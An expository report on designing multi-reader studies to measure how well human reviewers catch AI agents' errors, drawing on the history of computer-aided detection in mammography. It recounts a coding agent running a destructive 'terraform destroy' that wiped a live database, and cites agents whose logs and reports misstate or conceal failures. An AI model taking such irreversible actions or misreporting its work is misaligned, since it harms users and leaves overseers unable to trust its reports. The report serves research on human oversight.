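# Multi-reader studies for evaluating teams of people and AI agents on high-stakes tasks

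## What a reader study is and how it applies to agent work

A multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) study is an experiment in which several people judge many of the same cases, usually under two or more conditions, and the analysis accounts for differences among the people and among the cases. Medical researchers and regulators use it to test imaging equipment and the software that helps doctors read images. The same design can measure how well people catch the errors of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, such as changing code or gathering information from the web, with little human direction. Organisations that use agents on serious work often rely on a person to review what the agent has done or is about to do, and how much protection that person gives has to be measured.

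Alexey Grigorev was that person for his own website. He runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free courses, and he teaches Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a list (the state file) of everything it manages. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recounts working on a new laptop that lacked this file, so Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began to create duplicates of the whole site. Grigorev stopped it and told it to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive from his old computer that contained the real state file, and the agent unpacked it into the working folder without his noticing. The agent then proposed replacing the individual deletions with a single command, "terraform destroy". That made sense to him, so he let it run. The command deleted the live database and its automatic backups, and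 Amazon took a day to restore a copy it still held. Nolan (2026) reported in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* that Grigorev later wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent".

Measuring how often this happens requires a count of all the faulty proposals people were shown, including the ones they stopped and the ones whose harm nobody has noticed yet. Collecting more such stories would not provide that count. We would also want to know how often the same people block work that was fine, because someone who refuses every command will never lose a database but will get no use out of the agent.

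The reviewer is there to oversee the agent's work. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues define human oversight as monitoring an AI-supported task and intervening in it to reduce the risks sufficiently. In their account, whether oversight works depends on the overseer's access to the relevant facts, power over the outcome, self-control and fitting intentions. Grigorev had the power to stop the command and wanted to keep his database, but he didn't know that the state file had changed. Reader studies are good at measuring this kind of failure, where someone with the authority to intervene sees no reason to. They are much worse at measuring whether a reviewer who sees the error can stop the agent in time.

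### The basic study and its four outcomes

Gallas (2022) uses a breast-cancer study called VIPER to describe the parts of a reader study in *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis*, a seminar from the US Food and Drug Administration. The readers were certified to read mammograms (breast X-rays), and the cases were 716 women with dense breasts. The arms, or conditions being compared, were digital and film mammography; other studies compare the same image with and without a computer aid. For each case, the reader decided whether to recall the woman for further examination, then scored how suspicious the case was. Biopsy and follow-up served as the reference standard, the procedure that settles whether a case contains what the readers are looking for. The reference standard has to be independent of the readers' judgements, because otherwise the study would only measure how far they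 agree.

Each yes-or-no judgement then has one of four outcomes. In terms of agent work:

| | The work contains an error | The work is sound |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer flags it** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Reviewer passes it** | Miss | Correct pass |

The catch rate is the number of hits divided by the number of faulty cases. The false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of sound cases. In medicine, the catch rate is called sensitivity, and one minus the false-alarm rate is called specificity.

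Suppose a study contains 100 pieces of agent work, 20 of them faulty. One reviewer flags 14 of the faulty pieces and 8 of the 80 sound ones, for a catch rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Another reviewer flags all 100. His catch rate and false-alarm rate are both 100%, and his flags carry no information about which pieces are faulty. Overall accuracy can also mislead, because it depends on how many sound cases the experimenters included. In this study, a reviewer who passes everything catches no faults but is still right 80% of the time.

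### Separating skill from willingness to flag

Comparing two reviewers on a pair of rates is awkward when one has both more hits and more false alarms. She may be better at spotting errors, or she may just flag more readily. To tell these apart, researchers ask for a score as well as a decision. Say the first reviewer above had rated her suspicion of each piece from 1 to 5. Her scores might give these rates, depending on where one draws the line:

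| Flag work that scores | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8/20 = 40% | 2/80 = 2.5% |
| 4 or more | 14/20 = 70% | 8/80 = 10% |
| 3 or more | 17/20 = 85% | 20/80 = 25% |
| 2 or more | 19/20 = 95% | 40/80 = 50% |
| 1 or more | 20/20 = 100% | 80/80 = 100% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate for every row, joining the points from the bottom left corner. The area under the curve (AUC), 0.875 here, is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty piece gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. The example has 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs, and the reviewer's scores rank 1,400 of them correctly, again counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If the reviewer became so nervous that she flagged everything, she would move to the top right corner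 of the same curve, and the AUC would not change.

In VIPER, real readers moved along the ROC curve in this way when the experimenters raised the share of women with cancer from 11% to 29% to 50%. Gallas reports nearly identical ROC curves at all three levels, but the average recall decision moved up and to the right as the share rose, meaning that readers recalled more of the women with cancer and more of the women without it. They became more willing to recall women but no better at telling the two groups apart. Reporting only the catch rate would have made this change look like an improvement.

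A study of agent review needs to report sensitivity and specificity as well as AUC, because two reviewers with the same AUC can let through very different numbers of errors. When an agent changes live servers, the number of errors that get through depends partly on the reviewer's actual threshold for rejecting a change.

### From images to agent work

Most of the parts carry over without much strain:

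| Radiology | Reviewing an agent's work |
|---|---|
| Reader | Reviewer who accepts, corrects or rejects the result |
| A patient's images | One piece of agent work with its record of actions |
| Disease | An error in the work |
| Biopsy and follow-up | An error the experimenters inserted, or an independent check of the result |
| Recall or no recall | Flag or pass |
| Image with and without a computer aid | Two ways of reviewing, such as a full record and a summary |

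*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to a small reader study of an agent that operates a web browser. Twelve employees of a large technology firm judged whether the agent's finished answers were correct, using three kinds of summary. When the answer was wrong, their judgements were right 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that cited screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. When the answer was correct, the figures were 92%, 83% and 100%. People were good at recognising correct answers but poor at catching wrong ones, which the pooled accuracies of 57% to 77% obscure. These are only rough catch rates, because for some tasks the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a right answer. They also used different tasks for each kind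 of summary, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap between summaries.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing match to a reader study of agent work. Each of 36 people used a coding agent on six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the supplied checks fail in two, and had a silent defect that passed the checks in two. In a billing task, for instance, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable outcomes, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, and from 17% among self-described beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, so the analysis must allow for variance among both reviewers and cases. In reader-study terms, though, the three conditions are three kinds of case. Everyone reviewed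 in the same way, so the experiment gives a catch rate but has no study arms to compare.

The same study's confidence ratings are unsuitable for drawing an ROC curve. Participants rated their confidence that the final solution met the requirements, and in 79% of the misses they chose 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was about as high when they had resolved the defect, which was appropriate because the code was then correct. A rating of the finished product therefore mixes the agent's error with the reviewer's repair. For an ROC curve, reviewers would have to rate how strongly they suspected a defect in the agent's original output, before changing anything.

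This report distinguishes two arrangements. In *reviewing the agent's work*, the agent does the task and a person accepts, corrects or rejects the result, as Grigorev did. In *reviewing with an agent's help*, a person judges a case that exists independently of the agent, and the agent points out possible errors. Computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious places on a medical image, is an example of the second arrangement, so its disappointing record in mammography is evidence about that arrangement. A reviewer who has an agent's help can assume that whatever the agent hasn't flagged is fine, which is a form of automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine instead of checking other evidence). A reviewer of the agent's own work can trust it because it looks finished. Real teams mix the two arrangements. Some of the participants that Dissanayake and colleagues studied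 asked the coding agent to check the code it had just written, which gave them some help but not an independent check.

### What the method has to cope with

A tumour is there whether or not anyone runs software on the image, so researchers can show the same patient with and without the aid. That simple comparison isn't possible with an agent, because the agent creates the case that the reviewer judges, and without it there is nothing to review. The agent also writes much of the record the reviewer relies on, and that record can be wrong. In an earlier round of their research, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched a participant order a pizza with side dishes through the browser agent. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart, when the browser showed two. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point to agents whose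 reports conceal failures and whose stated reasoning does not match what drove their actions. The reference standard therefore has to rest on the state of the cart or the server, never on the agent's account of it.

Agent work also gives reviewers a lot to read. The record of one task can include reasoning, plans, tool calls and exchanges between several agents, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents produce it faster than users can meaningfully review it. Reading the record of a long task properly could take hours, which limits how many cases each reader can judge. In one part of VIPER, each reader judged 109 cases per type of image, whereas each participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study completed six tasks, each a single Python function. Review time also bears on the result. Participants in that study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they recognised and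 5.8 on those they missed, though some of that difference is presumably the time it takes to fix a defect once found. Even so, a study that gives reviewers twenty uninterrupted minutes per case may be a poor guide to how people perform when they have only three.

Radiologists in a reader study look at fixed images. A reviewer of agent work can run the code, try new inputs, open the website or question the agent, so two reviewers of the same case may see different evidence. Dissanayake and colleagues tracked how participants used this freedom. In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, participants made some check beyond the compulsory one. In only 40 of those did they address a risk specific to the task, and in 35 they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 and resolved it in 26, with two more resolved by other routes. Recording only a "miss" doesn't show whether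 the reviewer never looked in the right place or saw the incorrect output but didn't understand what it meant. Taking the tools away would make the task unlike real review work. But when Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues left the browser open to participants in their final experiment, many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden part of the difference between the two interfaces under test.

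One piece of work can also contain many errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) follows a person working with a group of agents on laboratory measurements. The human detected 12% of the subordinate agents' errors in two experiments and 26% in a third. Some of these catches required scientific expertise, such as noticing that measurement positions stayed on a 0.05 mm grid when the configured minimum step was 0.01 mm. The four-way table becomes ambiguous when a case contains several errors, because a reviewer who flags a harmless slip but overlooks a ruined measurement is still credited with a hit. When errors arise naturally, the denominator can include only those that somebody eventually noticed, so the true catch rate may well be lower.

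Finally, an agent given the same task twice will often do it differently. When participants asked the browser agent what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, ten of twelve completed attempts gave wrong answers, but not all in the same way. In six, the agent had estimated a youth price it could not find, and only three of those participants noticed. If these twelve people had been readers in a study, they would have been reading different cases. Experimenters can avoid this by recording one run and showing it to everyone, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did in their later experiments. That makes reviewers comparable, but the result then depends on which runs were recorded. Theirs came from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, and a current agent would probably make mistakes in other places. Recording also covers only the finished work. If reviewers can question the agent,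 its answers will again vary from person to person unless the experimenters script those too.

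## What computer-aided detection in mammography taught

In the late 1990s, most screening mammograms in the United States were each read by a single radiologist, and about one cancer in five was missed. Many of the missed cancers were visible on the earlier films once someone knew where to look, so software that marked suspicious areas seemed an obvious remedy. Computer-aided detection became routine within about ten years, even though large studies of everyday practice mostly found no benefit.

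### From early estimates to routine use

*Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography* (Burhenne, 2000) illustrates the early reasoning. The researchers collected 427 earlier mammograms of women whose cancers radiologists had found at a later screening. Panels of radiologists who did not know which women had cancer judged that 115 of these mammograms had warranted recall. The software marked the cancer in 89 of the 115 (77%). Counting those 115 as missed, the original radiologists had caught 427 of 542 cancers (79%), and catching the 89 as well would have raised that to 95%.

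But this part of the study tested the software on old films, and no radiologist used it. The 95% holds only if radiologists act on every correct mark. Separately, the researchers measured how often 14 radiologists recalled women in everyday work before and after their clinics installed CAD, and found no significant increase (8.3% before, 7.6% after). Neither part of the study showed radiologists catching more cancers.

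The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first computer-aided detection system for mammography, R2 Technology's ImageChecker, on 26 June 1998, according to Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)*. In its announcement, the FDA (1998) stated that the device raised radiologists' detection from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88. It also estimated that radiologists overlooked about half of the 20 cancers they missed, while the other half looked benign. If the software marked 77% of the ten overlooked cancers and radiologists acted on every mark, they would detect 87.7 cancers in 100. The announcement contains no calculation, so the match may be a coincidence, but one can reach the FDA's figure without any radiologist using the device.

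Evidence for a second CAD product had the same two parts. According to Innolitics' summary, the sensitivity study ran the software on earlier examinations that radiologists had read as negative, and ten radiologists took part in a separate study of specificity. Publicity blurred the difference between potential and measured benefit. *Computers Significantly Increase Breast Cancer Detection Rate* (2004), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, was based on a finding that specialists "had the potential" to identify 71% of missed cancers.

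Some early studies did measure what radiologists decided. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists read 120 cases, 31 of them with cancers that an earlier screening had missed. With CAD, their catch rate rose from 32.2% to 42.1% and their false-alarm rate from 16.9% to 23.9%. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* describes a more encouraging result from Freer and Ulissey. Radiologists in a community breast centre recorded a judgement before and after seeing CAD's marks. They found 41 cancers unaided and 49 with the marks, while the recall rate rose only from 6.5% to 7.7%. But eight extra cancers is a small number, and radiologists who know they will see the marks may search less carefully the first time.

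Spending on CAD then grew faster than the evidence for it. In 2001, radiologists used CAD on less than 5% of US screening mammograms. In 2002, Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, increased its payment for CAD, which did not depend on whether CAD found anything. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD on 74% of Medicare screening mammograms, and it eventually cost the country more than $400 million a year.

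### What happened in practice

Joshua Fenton and colleagues (2007) linked the records of 43 mammography facilities in three US states to cancer registries, covering 429,345 mammograms from 1998 to 2002. They counted a cancer as missed if a woman received a diagnosis within a year of a negative reading. Seven facilities adopted CAD during the study, with these results:

| | Before CAD | With CAD |
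|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| False-alarm rate | 9.8% | 12.8% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 screens | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 screens | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The increases in false alarms and biopsies were far too large to be chance, but the increase in the catch rate could easily have been, because only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer. Fenton's team estimated that it would take about 750,000 mammograms to determine whether CAD raises the catch rate.

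Fenton's team also reported that overall accuracy was lower with CAD, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.871 against 0.919 without it. Robert Nishikawa, a CAD researcher at the University of Chicago, told the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging that the curve looked incorrect to him. A rough check gives his objection some support. If readers' suspicion scores follow bell curves of equal width for women with and without cancer, the pairs of rates in the table imply an AUC of 0.936 before CAD and 0.934 with it. This check can't refute the team's result, because it ignores their adjustments for differences among women, radiologists and facilities. But it suggests that the radiologists at these seven facilities mostly became more willing to recall women, and no better or worse at telling who had cancer.

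The same calculation for the 2003 reader study gives an AUC of 0.64 both with and without CAD. So the study shows much the same thing as the disappointing data from practice, and it seems favourable only if you consider the catch rate alone.

Other data from clinical practice were mixed. Yee's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes a 2008 study in which sensitivity rose with only a small increase in recalls. In 2011, Fenton's team reported on 1.6 million mammograms from 90 facilities. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, recall rose from 8.4% to 8.9% at the facilities that adopted CAD, a much smaller change than in the team's 2007 study, and sensitivity did not change.

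Fiona Gilbert of the University of Aberdeen led the large randomised trial of this period, published as *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008). In Britain and many other European countries, two people read each mammogram, and the trial tested whether one reader using computer-aided detection (CAD) could match them. The researchers randomly assigned 31,057 women at three English centres to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, in a ratio of 1:1:28. Nearly all the women were assigned to both, so the researchers could compare the two methods on the same women. In that group, double reading found 199 of 227 cancers (87.7%) and single reading with CAD found 198 (87.2%). The proportion of women recalled for further tests was 3.4% with double reading and 3.9% with CAD, a small but statistically significant difference.

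These catch rates are too high, as AuntMinnie (2008) reported, because the researchers did not yet have complete data on interval cancers, those found between screenings. The two methods also found partly different cancers, despite their close totals. If the 227 were the cancers that at least one method found, both methods found 170 of them, double reading alone found 29, and the reader with CAD alone found 28. Most importantly, the trial had no arm in which one person read without CAD. It was good evidence that a British clinic could replace its second reader with CAD, but it didn't show whether adding CAD would help an American clinic with one reader.

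Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015) studied CAD in US practice with far more data. They compared 495,818 digital screening mammograms that radiologists read with CAD and 129,807 that they read without it, from 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 screens either way. Excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD, in case they needed time to learn it, did not change the findings.

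The most worrying result came from the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. When a woman had cancer, the odds of her radiologist recalling her were about half as high with CAD (adjusted odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). That interval runs from a very large harm to almost none. These radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD, which would include about 230 women with cancer at the study's overall rate, and Lehman's team urged caution about the result.

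### What an observational comparison cannot show

The women in Lehman's study were not randomly assigned to have their mammograms read with or without CAD. Non-Hispanic white women made up 83% of those whose mammograms were read with CAD and 49% of the others. The researchers adjusted for age, time since the last mammogram and a few other factors, but clinics may still have used CAD on harder cases. Comparing the same radiologists with and without CAD removes differences in skill but not differences between workplaces, and many of these radiologists used CAD at one site and not at another. The study is therefore strong evidence that CAD was not producing a large benefit, but weak evidence that it caused radiologists to miss cancers.

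Sensitivity is also hard to interpret when nobody knows the true number of cancers. Suppose radiologists find 80 cancers and another 20 surface within a year, for a sensitivity of 80%. CAD then helps them find five more, all so slow-growing that they would not have surfaced within the year. Those five add to both the cancers found and the total known, so sensitivity rises by only one point, to 81% (85/105). This is a fair objection to comparing sensitivity, but it doesn't explain the lack of benefit from CAD in Lehman's data, because extra cancers would have raised the number found per 1,000 screens, and that number was the same with and without CAD.

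### Why practice fell short of the estimates

The assumption that readers act on every correct mark was badly wrong. In *Clinically missed cancer* (Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2012), eight radiologists read 300 examinations, including 66 with cancers that radiologists had missed in the clinic. Health Imaging's *AJR: Mammo CAD boosts sensitivity + recall rate* reports that CAD raised sensitivity from 55% to 61% and the average number of women recalled from 76 to 86. Of the cancers that a radiologist had overlooked and the software had correctly marked, the radiologist found an average of 3.75 because of the marks and ignored 9.25, or 71%. If we apply the same rate to Burhenne's 89 marked cancers, radiologists would have caught about 26 of them, and sensitivity would have risen from 79% to 84%, well short of 95%. A gain of that size is also too small for a study with 156 cancers in its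 CAD group to detect reliably.

The pattern is similar for chest X-rays. *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography* describes an experiment in which software marked 59 lung cancers that readers had overlooked, and the readers dismissed 46 of them.

One reason radiologists ignore correct marks is that nearly all marks are wrong, so dismissing them is a sensible habit. Fenton's team reported almost 2,000 false marks for each mark on a cancer, and Nishikawa's group noted that a radiologist might read several thousand mammograms before CAD proved useful.

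Misjudging the odds seems a less likely reason for ignoring marks. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022) told 28 radiologists how common cancer was, how often a hypothetical CAD system was right, and what it had concluded about a mammogram they could not see. If 5 in 1,000 women have cancer, and the system flags 95% of those with cancer and 25% of those without, a positive result means a 1.9% chance of cancer. Across all the combinations tested, the radiologists' estimates were too high by an average of 30 percentage points, and how common cancer was had no significant effect on their estimates. People who overrate a positive result should recall too many women, which fits Fenton's data but doesn't explain the ignored marks. When radiologists can see the image, I suspect that many look at the marked place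 and are not persuaded. The FDA estimated that half of missed cancers look benign, and a mark does little to help a reader who has already looked at the cancer and misjudged it.

Enrichment, which means including a larger share of faulty cases than occurs in practice, is another possible explanation. About a quarter of the cases in the 2003 study contained cancer, against about 1 in 200 in ordinary screening. Its readers saw 340 marks, and the software had marked 16 of the 31 cancers, so a mark was far more likely to be worth checking than in a clinic. Enrichment can also make readers more willing to recall, as it did in VIPER. But it can't be the whole explanation. Nishikawa's readers also had an enriched set and still ignored most of the correct marks, and a later large reader study with digital mammograms found that CAD had no effect on radiologists' readings.

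Another possible explanation is that radiologists did not use CAD as labelled. The FDA's announcement described a fixed order in which the radiologist reads the mammogram as usual, switches on the software, then looks again at the marked places. CAD was supposed to add findings, never to remove them. Fenton told Diagnostic Imaging that earlier favourable studies might reflect use in this order, and that some radiologists in the community might be finding a suspicious area themselves, then deciding against recall after consulting CAD. In Health Imaging's *Breast CAD Sharpens Mammo Practice*, the radiologist Liane Philpotts warned colleagues never to begin with the marks. Departing from the labelled use could explain a lower catch rate like the one among Lehman's 107 radiologists, and experiments with wrong prompts, discussed later, make this explanation plausible. However, neither Fenton's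 nor Lehman's team recorded the order in which people worked, so their data can't confirm it. It also fits poorly with Fenton's first study, in which recalls went up.

From this record, I think the first explanation accounts for most of the error in the forecasts, and false marks are a large part of the reason behind it. Off-label use may have added some harm, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

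### A Swedish trial of modern AI

Machine help need not fail. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a randomised trial with about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists using AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for ordinary double reading. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Interim results had already shown a 44% reduction in reading work, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

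The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The result met that criterion but did not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

These rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Given the reported sensitivities, screening must have found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. Most of the gain in sensitivity therefore comes from extra cancers found at screening, and only a little from fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The trial is still much better evidence than anything the makers of early CAD had, because it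 randomly assigned women to readings with or without AI.

The AI was also used differently from older CAD, which marked every mammogram without changing how much human reading it received. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the AI sent low- and intermediate-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk examinations to two, and it gave the radiologists decision support. The Swedish result reflects this whole arrangement, so we can't tell how much came from better software and how much from using the second reader's time where cancer was more likely.

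### Lessons for agent studies

The CAD record is most relevant to checkers, such as a second agent that inspects a coding agent's changes and warns the person who approves them. If a checker marks 80% of the errors that reviewers usually miss, the mammography results give us no reason to expect reviewers to catch 80% of them. A study has to collect the final decisions reviewers make when they can see the marks, on both sound and faulty work. The sound work should include false warnings at the rate the checker produces them in real use.

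Experimenters can also study why correct warnings fail by logging, for each planted error, whether the checker marked it, whether the reviewer opened the marked place, and what the reviewer concluded. If reviewers never open the marked place, fewer false warnings might help. If they open it and pass the work anyway, the warning probably needs evidence, such as a failing test that shows a refund missing from the total. I expect the second failure to be common, because Dissanayake and colleagues' participants sometimes checked the right risk and still did not recognise the defect.

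The current US rule for CAD software, as Innolitics reproduces it, requires evidence that the device improves readers' performance "when used in accordance with the instructions for use". That is reasonable for a manufacturer, but a company that relies on its reviewers also needs to know how they perform when they are busy and read the checker's warnings first. An experiment could test the effect of the instructions by enforcing the prescribed order for some reviewers and letting others use the checker as they like.

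Researchers who study agents can plant errors, which gives them an advantage over those who study screening. Lehman and Gommers had to wait for missed cancers to surface, and their totals depended partly on what the readers found. When experimenters plant 40 errors, every arm is scored against the same 40. Planting errors also makes it fairly easy to test a Swedish-style arrangement, in which a checker decides which agent actions get a second reviewer. Such a test needs many planted errors in work that the checker rates as safe, since only one person will review that work.

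By the time Lehman's team did their analysis, CAD was so common that the 107 radiologists who read both with and without it typically used it for 93% of their mammograms, which left little unaided reading for comparison. An organisation that switches on a checker for everyone at once will have the same problem within weeks. Leaving the checker off for a random share of low-risk work would preserve a comparison, but some errors it would have helped to catch there may be missed.

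## Choosing what to compare and in what order

Gilbert's trial couldn't show what computer-aided detection adds to a single reader, because no arm had one person reading unaided. Studies of agent review can fail in the same way, and later analysis can't make up for a missing arm.

### Five arms and what each comparison answers

Take a company whose coding agent changes its billing software while an engineer approves each change. The company could let the agent work alone, have the engineer write the changes by hand (the person alone), have her review the agent's changes, have her review them with a checker's warnings, or have two engineers review each change. Each pairing answers a different question:

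| Compare | With | To find out |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer reviewing the agent's changes | Agent alone | What the review adds |
| Engineer reviewing the agent's changes | Engineer writing the changes by hand | Whether using the agent makes the result better or worse |
| Agent alone | Engineer writing the changes by hand | Which of them does the task better |
| Engineer reviewing with a checker | Engineer reviewing without one | Whether the checker helps |
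| Engineer reviewing with a checker | Two engineers reviewing | Whether a checker can replace a second reviewer |

In a study that tests a checker, the "person alone" is an engineer who reviews changes without its warnings. If the agent does the task itself, the person alone has to do the whole task by hand. She has no agent's work to flag errors in, so researchers can't measure a catch rate and have to grade the finished work in both arms.

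The agent-alone arm needs no participants. Experimenters already have a reference standard for every case, so they only need to count how many of the agent's changes were sound. But that count depends on the mix of cases they chose, which usually contains more faulty ones than real work does. The reviewer described earlier catches 70% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of sound work. If 200 of 1,000 changes are faulty, she stops 140 errors and blocks 80 sound changes. If only 20 are faulty, she stops 14 and blocks 98, and the agent is more accurate without her, at 98% against about 90%. She is still worth having if a faulty change does more than seven times as much harm as a wrongly blocked one (98/14), as it easily could if the fault might delete a database.

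A second reviewer adds less than the average catch rate suggests, because people tend to miss the same errors. Suppose each reviewer has an 8% chance of catching one error and a 75% chance of catching another, the lowest and highest rates among Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks. Two reviewers working independently would catch the first error 15% of the time and the second 94%, an average of 55%. They would catch 66% if each reviewer had the average chance, about 42%, of catching either error. If several people review each case alone, experimenters can estimate a pair's catch rate without a separate arm by pairing the judgements afterwards and counting an error as caught when either person flagged it. They need a two-person arm if the reviewers would discuss the work or be less careful because someone else was checking too.

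### Why beating the person alone is not enough

If a person gets 60% of cases right, an agent gets 80%, and the two together get 70%, the team does better than the person but worse than the agent. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls it *augmentation* when the team beats the person alone, and *synergy* when it beats both the person alone and the AI alone.

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). The relative ability of the person and the AI mattered most. Teams beat the person by 0.46 when the person was stronger, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

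Those experiments mostly used AI that predates generative models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds two qualifications: Vaccaro's team found no overall effect in either direction in the studies from 2022–23, and the losses were in decision tasks, while teams creating content made gains. Approving or rejecting an agent's work is a decision task, so the second qualification gives little reason to expect reviewers to avoid the losses.

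*AutoAnalysis* (2026), the successor to that meta-analysis, has far more data and a similar result. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations across 1,955 results, but they did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The older estimate of that gap, 0.23, lies inside the interval, so the gap may not have grown, but it hasn't closed. Results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor forecast for any particular task. The comparison with the better of the two rests on only 171 results, because fewer than one in ten came with a measurement of the AI working alone, so most of this research can't show whether the person improved on the AI.

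Some of the team's measured loss may come from how researchers choose the baseline. If they pick the better of the person alone and the AI alone after seeing the results, they favour whichever had a lucky sample, which makes the team look worse when the two perform similarly. They can avoid this by naming the comparison in advance. An organisation deciding whether human review is worth its cost should compare the team with the agent alone.

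*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) shows how much adding an AI-only arm can change the interpretation. In the study, 227 radiologists judged chest X-rays, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their accuracy, but the predictions on average did not. The AI's predictions alone were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists, so without that comparison one might wrongly conclude that the predictions contained nothing useful. The radiologists moved towards the AI's predictions, which helped when the predictions were confident and hurt when they were uncertain. Agarwal's team concludes that the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgments, although both came from the same image. The team estimates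 that most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

This carries over only partly, because "accuracy" here means agreement with a panel of five specialists, and the AI was an image classifier published in 2019 that gave probabilities without reasons. A reviewer can run an agent's code and see it fail, which is much better evidence than a probability.

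A large improvement over the person alone can leave the same question open. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent*, tested ClinGeX, an agent that helps specialists interpret genetic findings. The table gives the share of cases in which the specialists' final conclusion matched that of an expert panel:

| | Specialist alone | With DeepSeek, a general chatbot | With ClinGeX |
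|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing a genetic variant | 22.2% | 15.6% | 51.1% |
| Interpreting a rare disease | 28.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% |
| Choosing cancer treatment | 31.1% | 20.0% | 64.4% |

The DeepSeek arm was a good addition because it shows that access to just any AI model doesn't produce the gain. But Zheng's team did not report how ClinGeX performed alone on these cases. On a separate benchmark of 223 cases, it agreed with the expert reference 71.7% of the time, which is higher than any figure in the table. The cases and scoring were different, so this doesn't prove that the specialists made ClinGeX's answers worse. Running ClinGeX alone on the 135 cases in the reader study would have answered that question with little extra work.

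### What the FDA recommends

The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) is the agency's guidance on reader studies of computer-aided detection. Manufacturers may depart from it but should expect to explain why. For most devices, the FDA considers readers working without the software to be the most relevant control. If the software is meant to act as a second reader, the control can instead be two clinicians. A manufacturer can also compare its device directly with one already on the market. Readers should work the same way in the control and device arms, and all arms should use the same cases, or at least cases from the same population.

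The suggested controls do not include software working alone. The FDA covers standalone performance in a separate guidance document, and its rule for these devices, described earlier, sets augmentation as the standard. That standard makes sense for a product that a doctor will always use. A company that could let its agent act without review also needs the other standard.

The FDA first issued this guidance in 2012 and made minor updates to the 2020 version in September 2022. In July 2026, the FDA still listed the 2022 version as final, and its device centre's agenda, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, included no revision. In April 2026, the agency refused a petition to conditionally exempt several types of radiology software from premarket review, as Carey reported in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The petitioner had argued that radiologists would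 readily notice changes that made such software less safe or effective. The FDA replied that a doctor may not know whether the output for a particular patient was right until after it has contributed to a misdiagnosis.

### Judging twice in one sitting

In a *sequential design*, the reviewer judges a case, sees the software's output, and judges the same case again. The two judgements come from the same person within minutes, so differences between people or between days can't obscure the software's effect. The design also records every change of mind, including changes from right to wrong.

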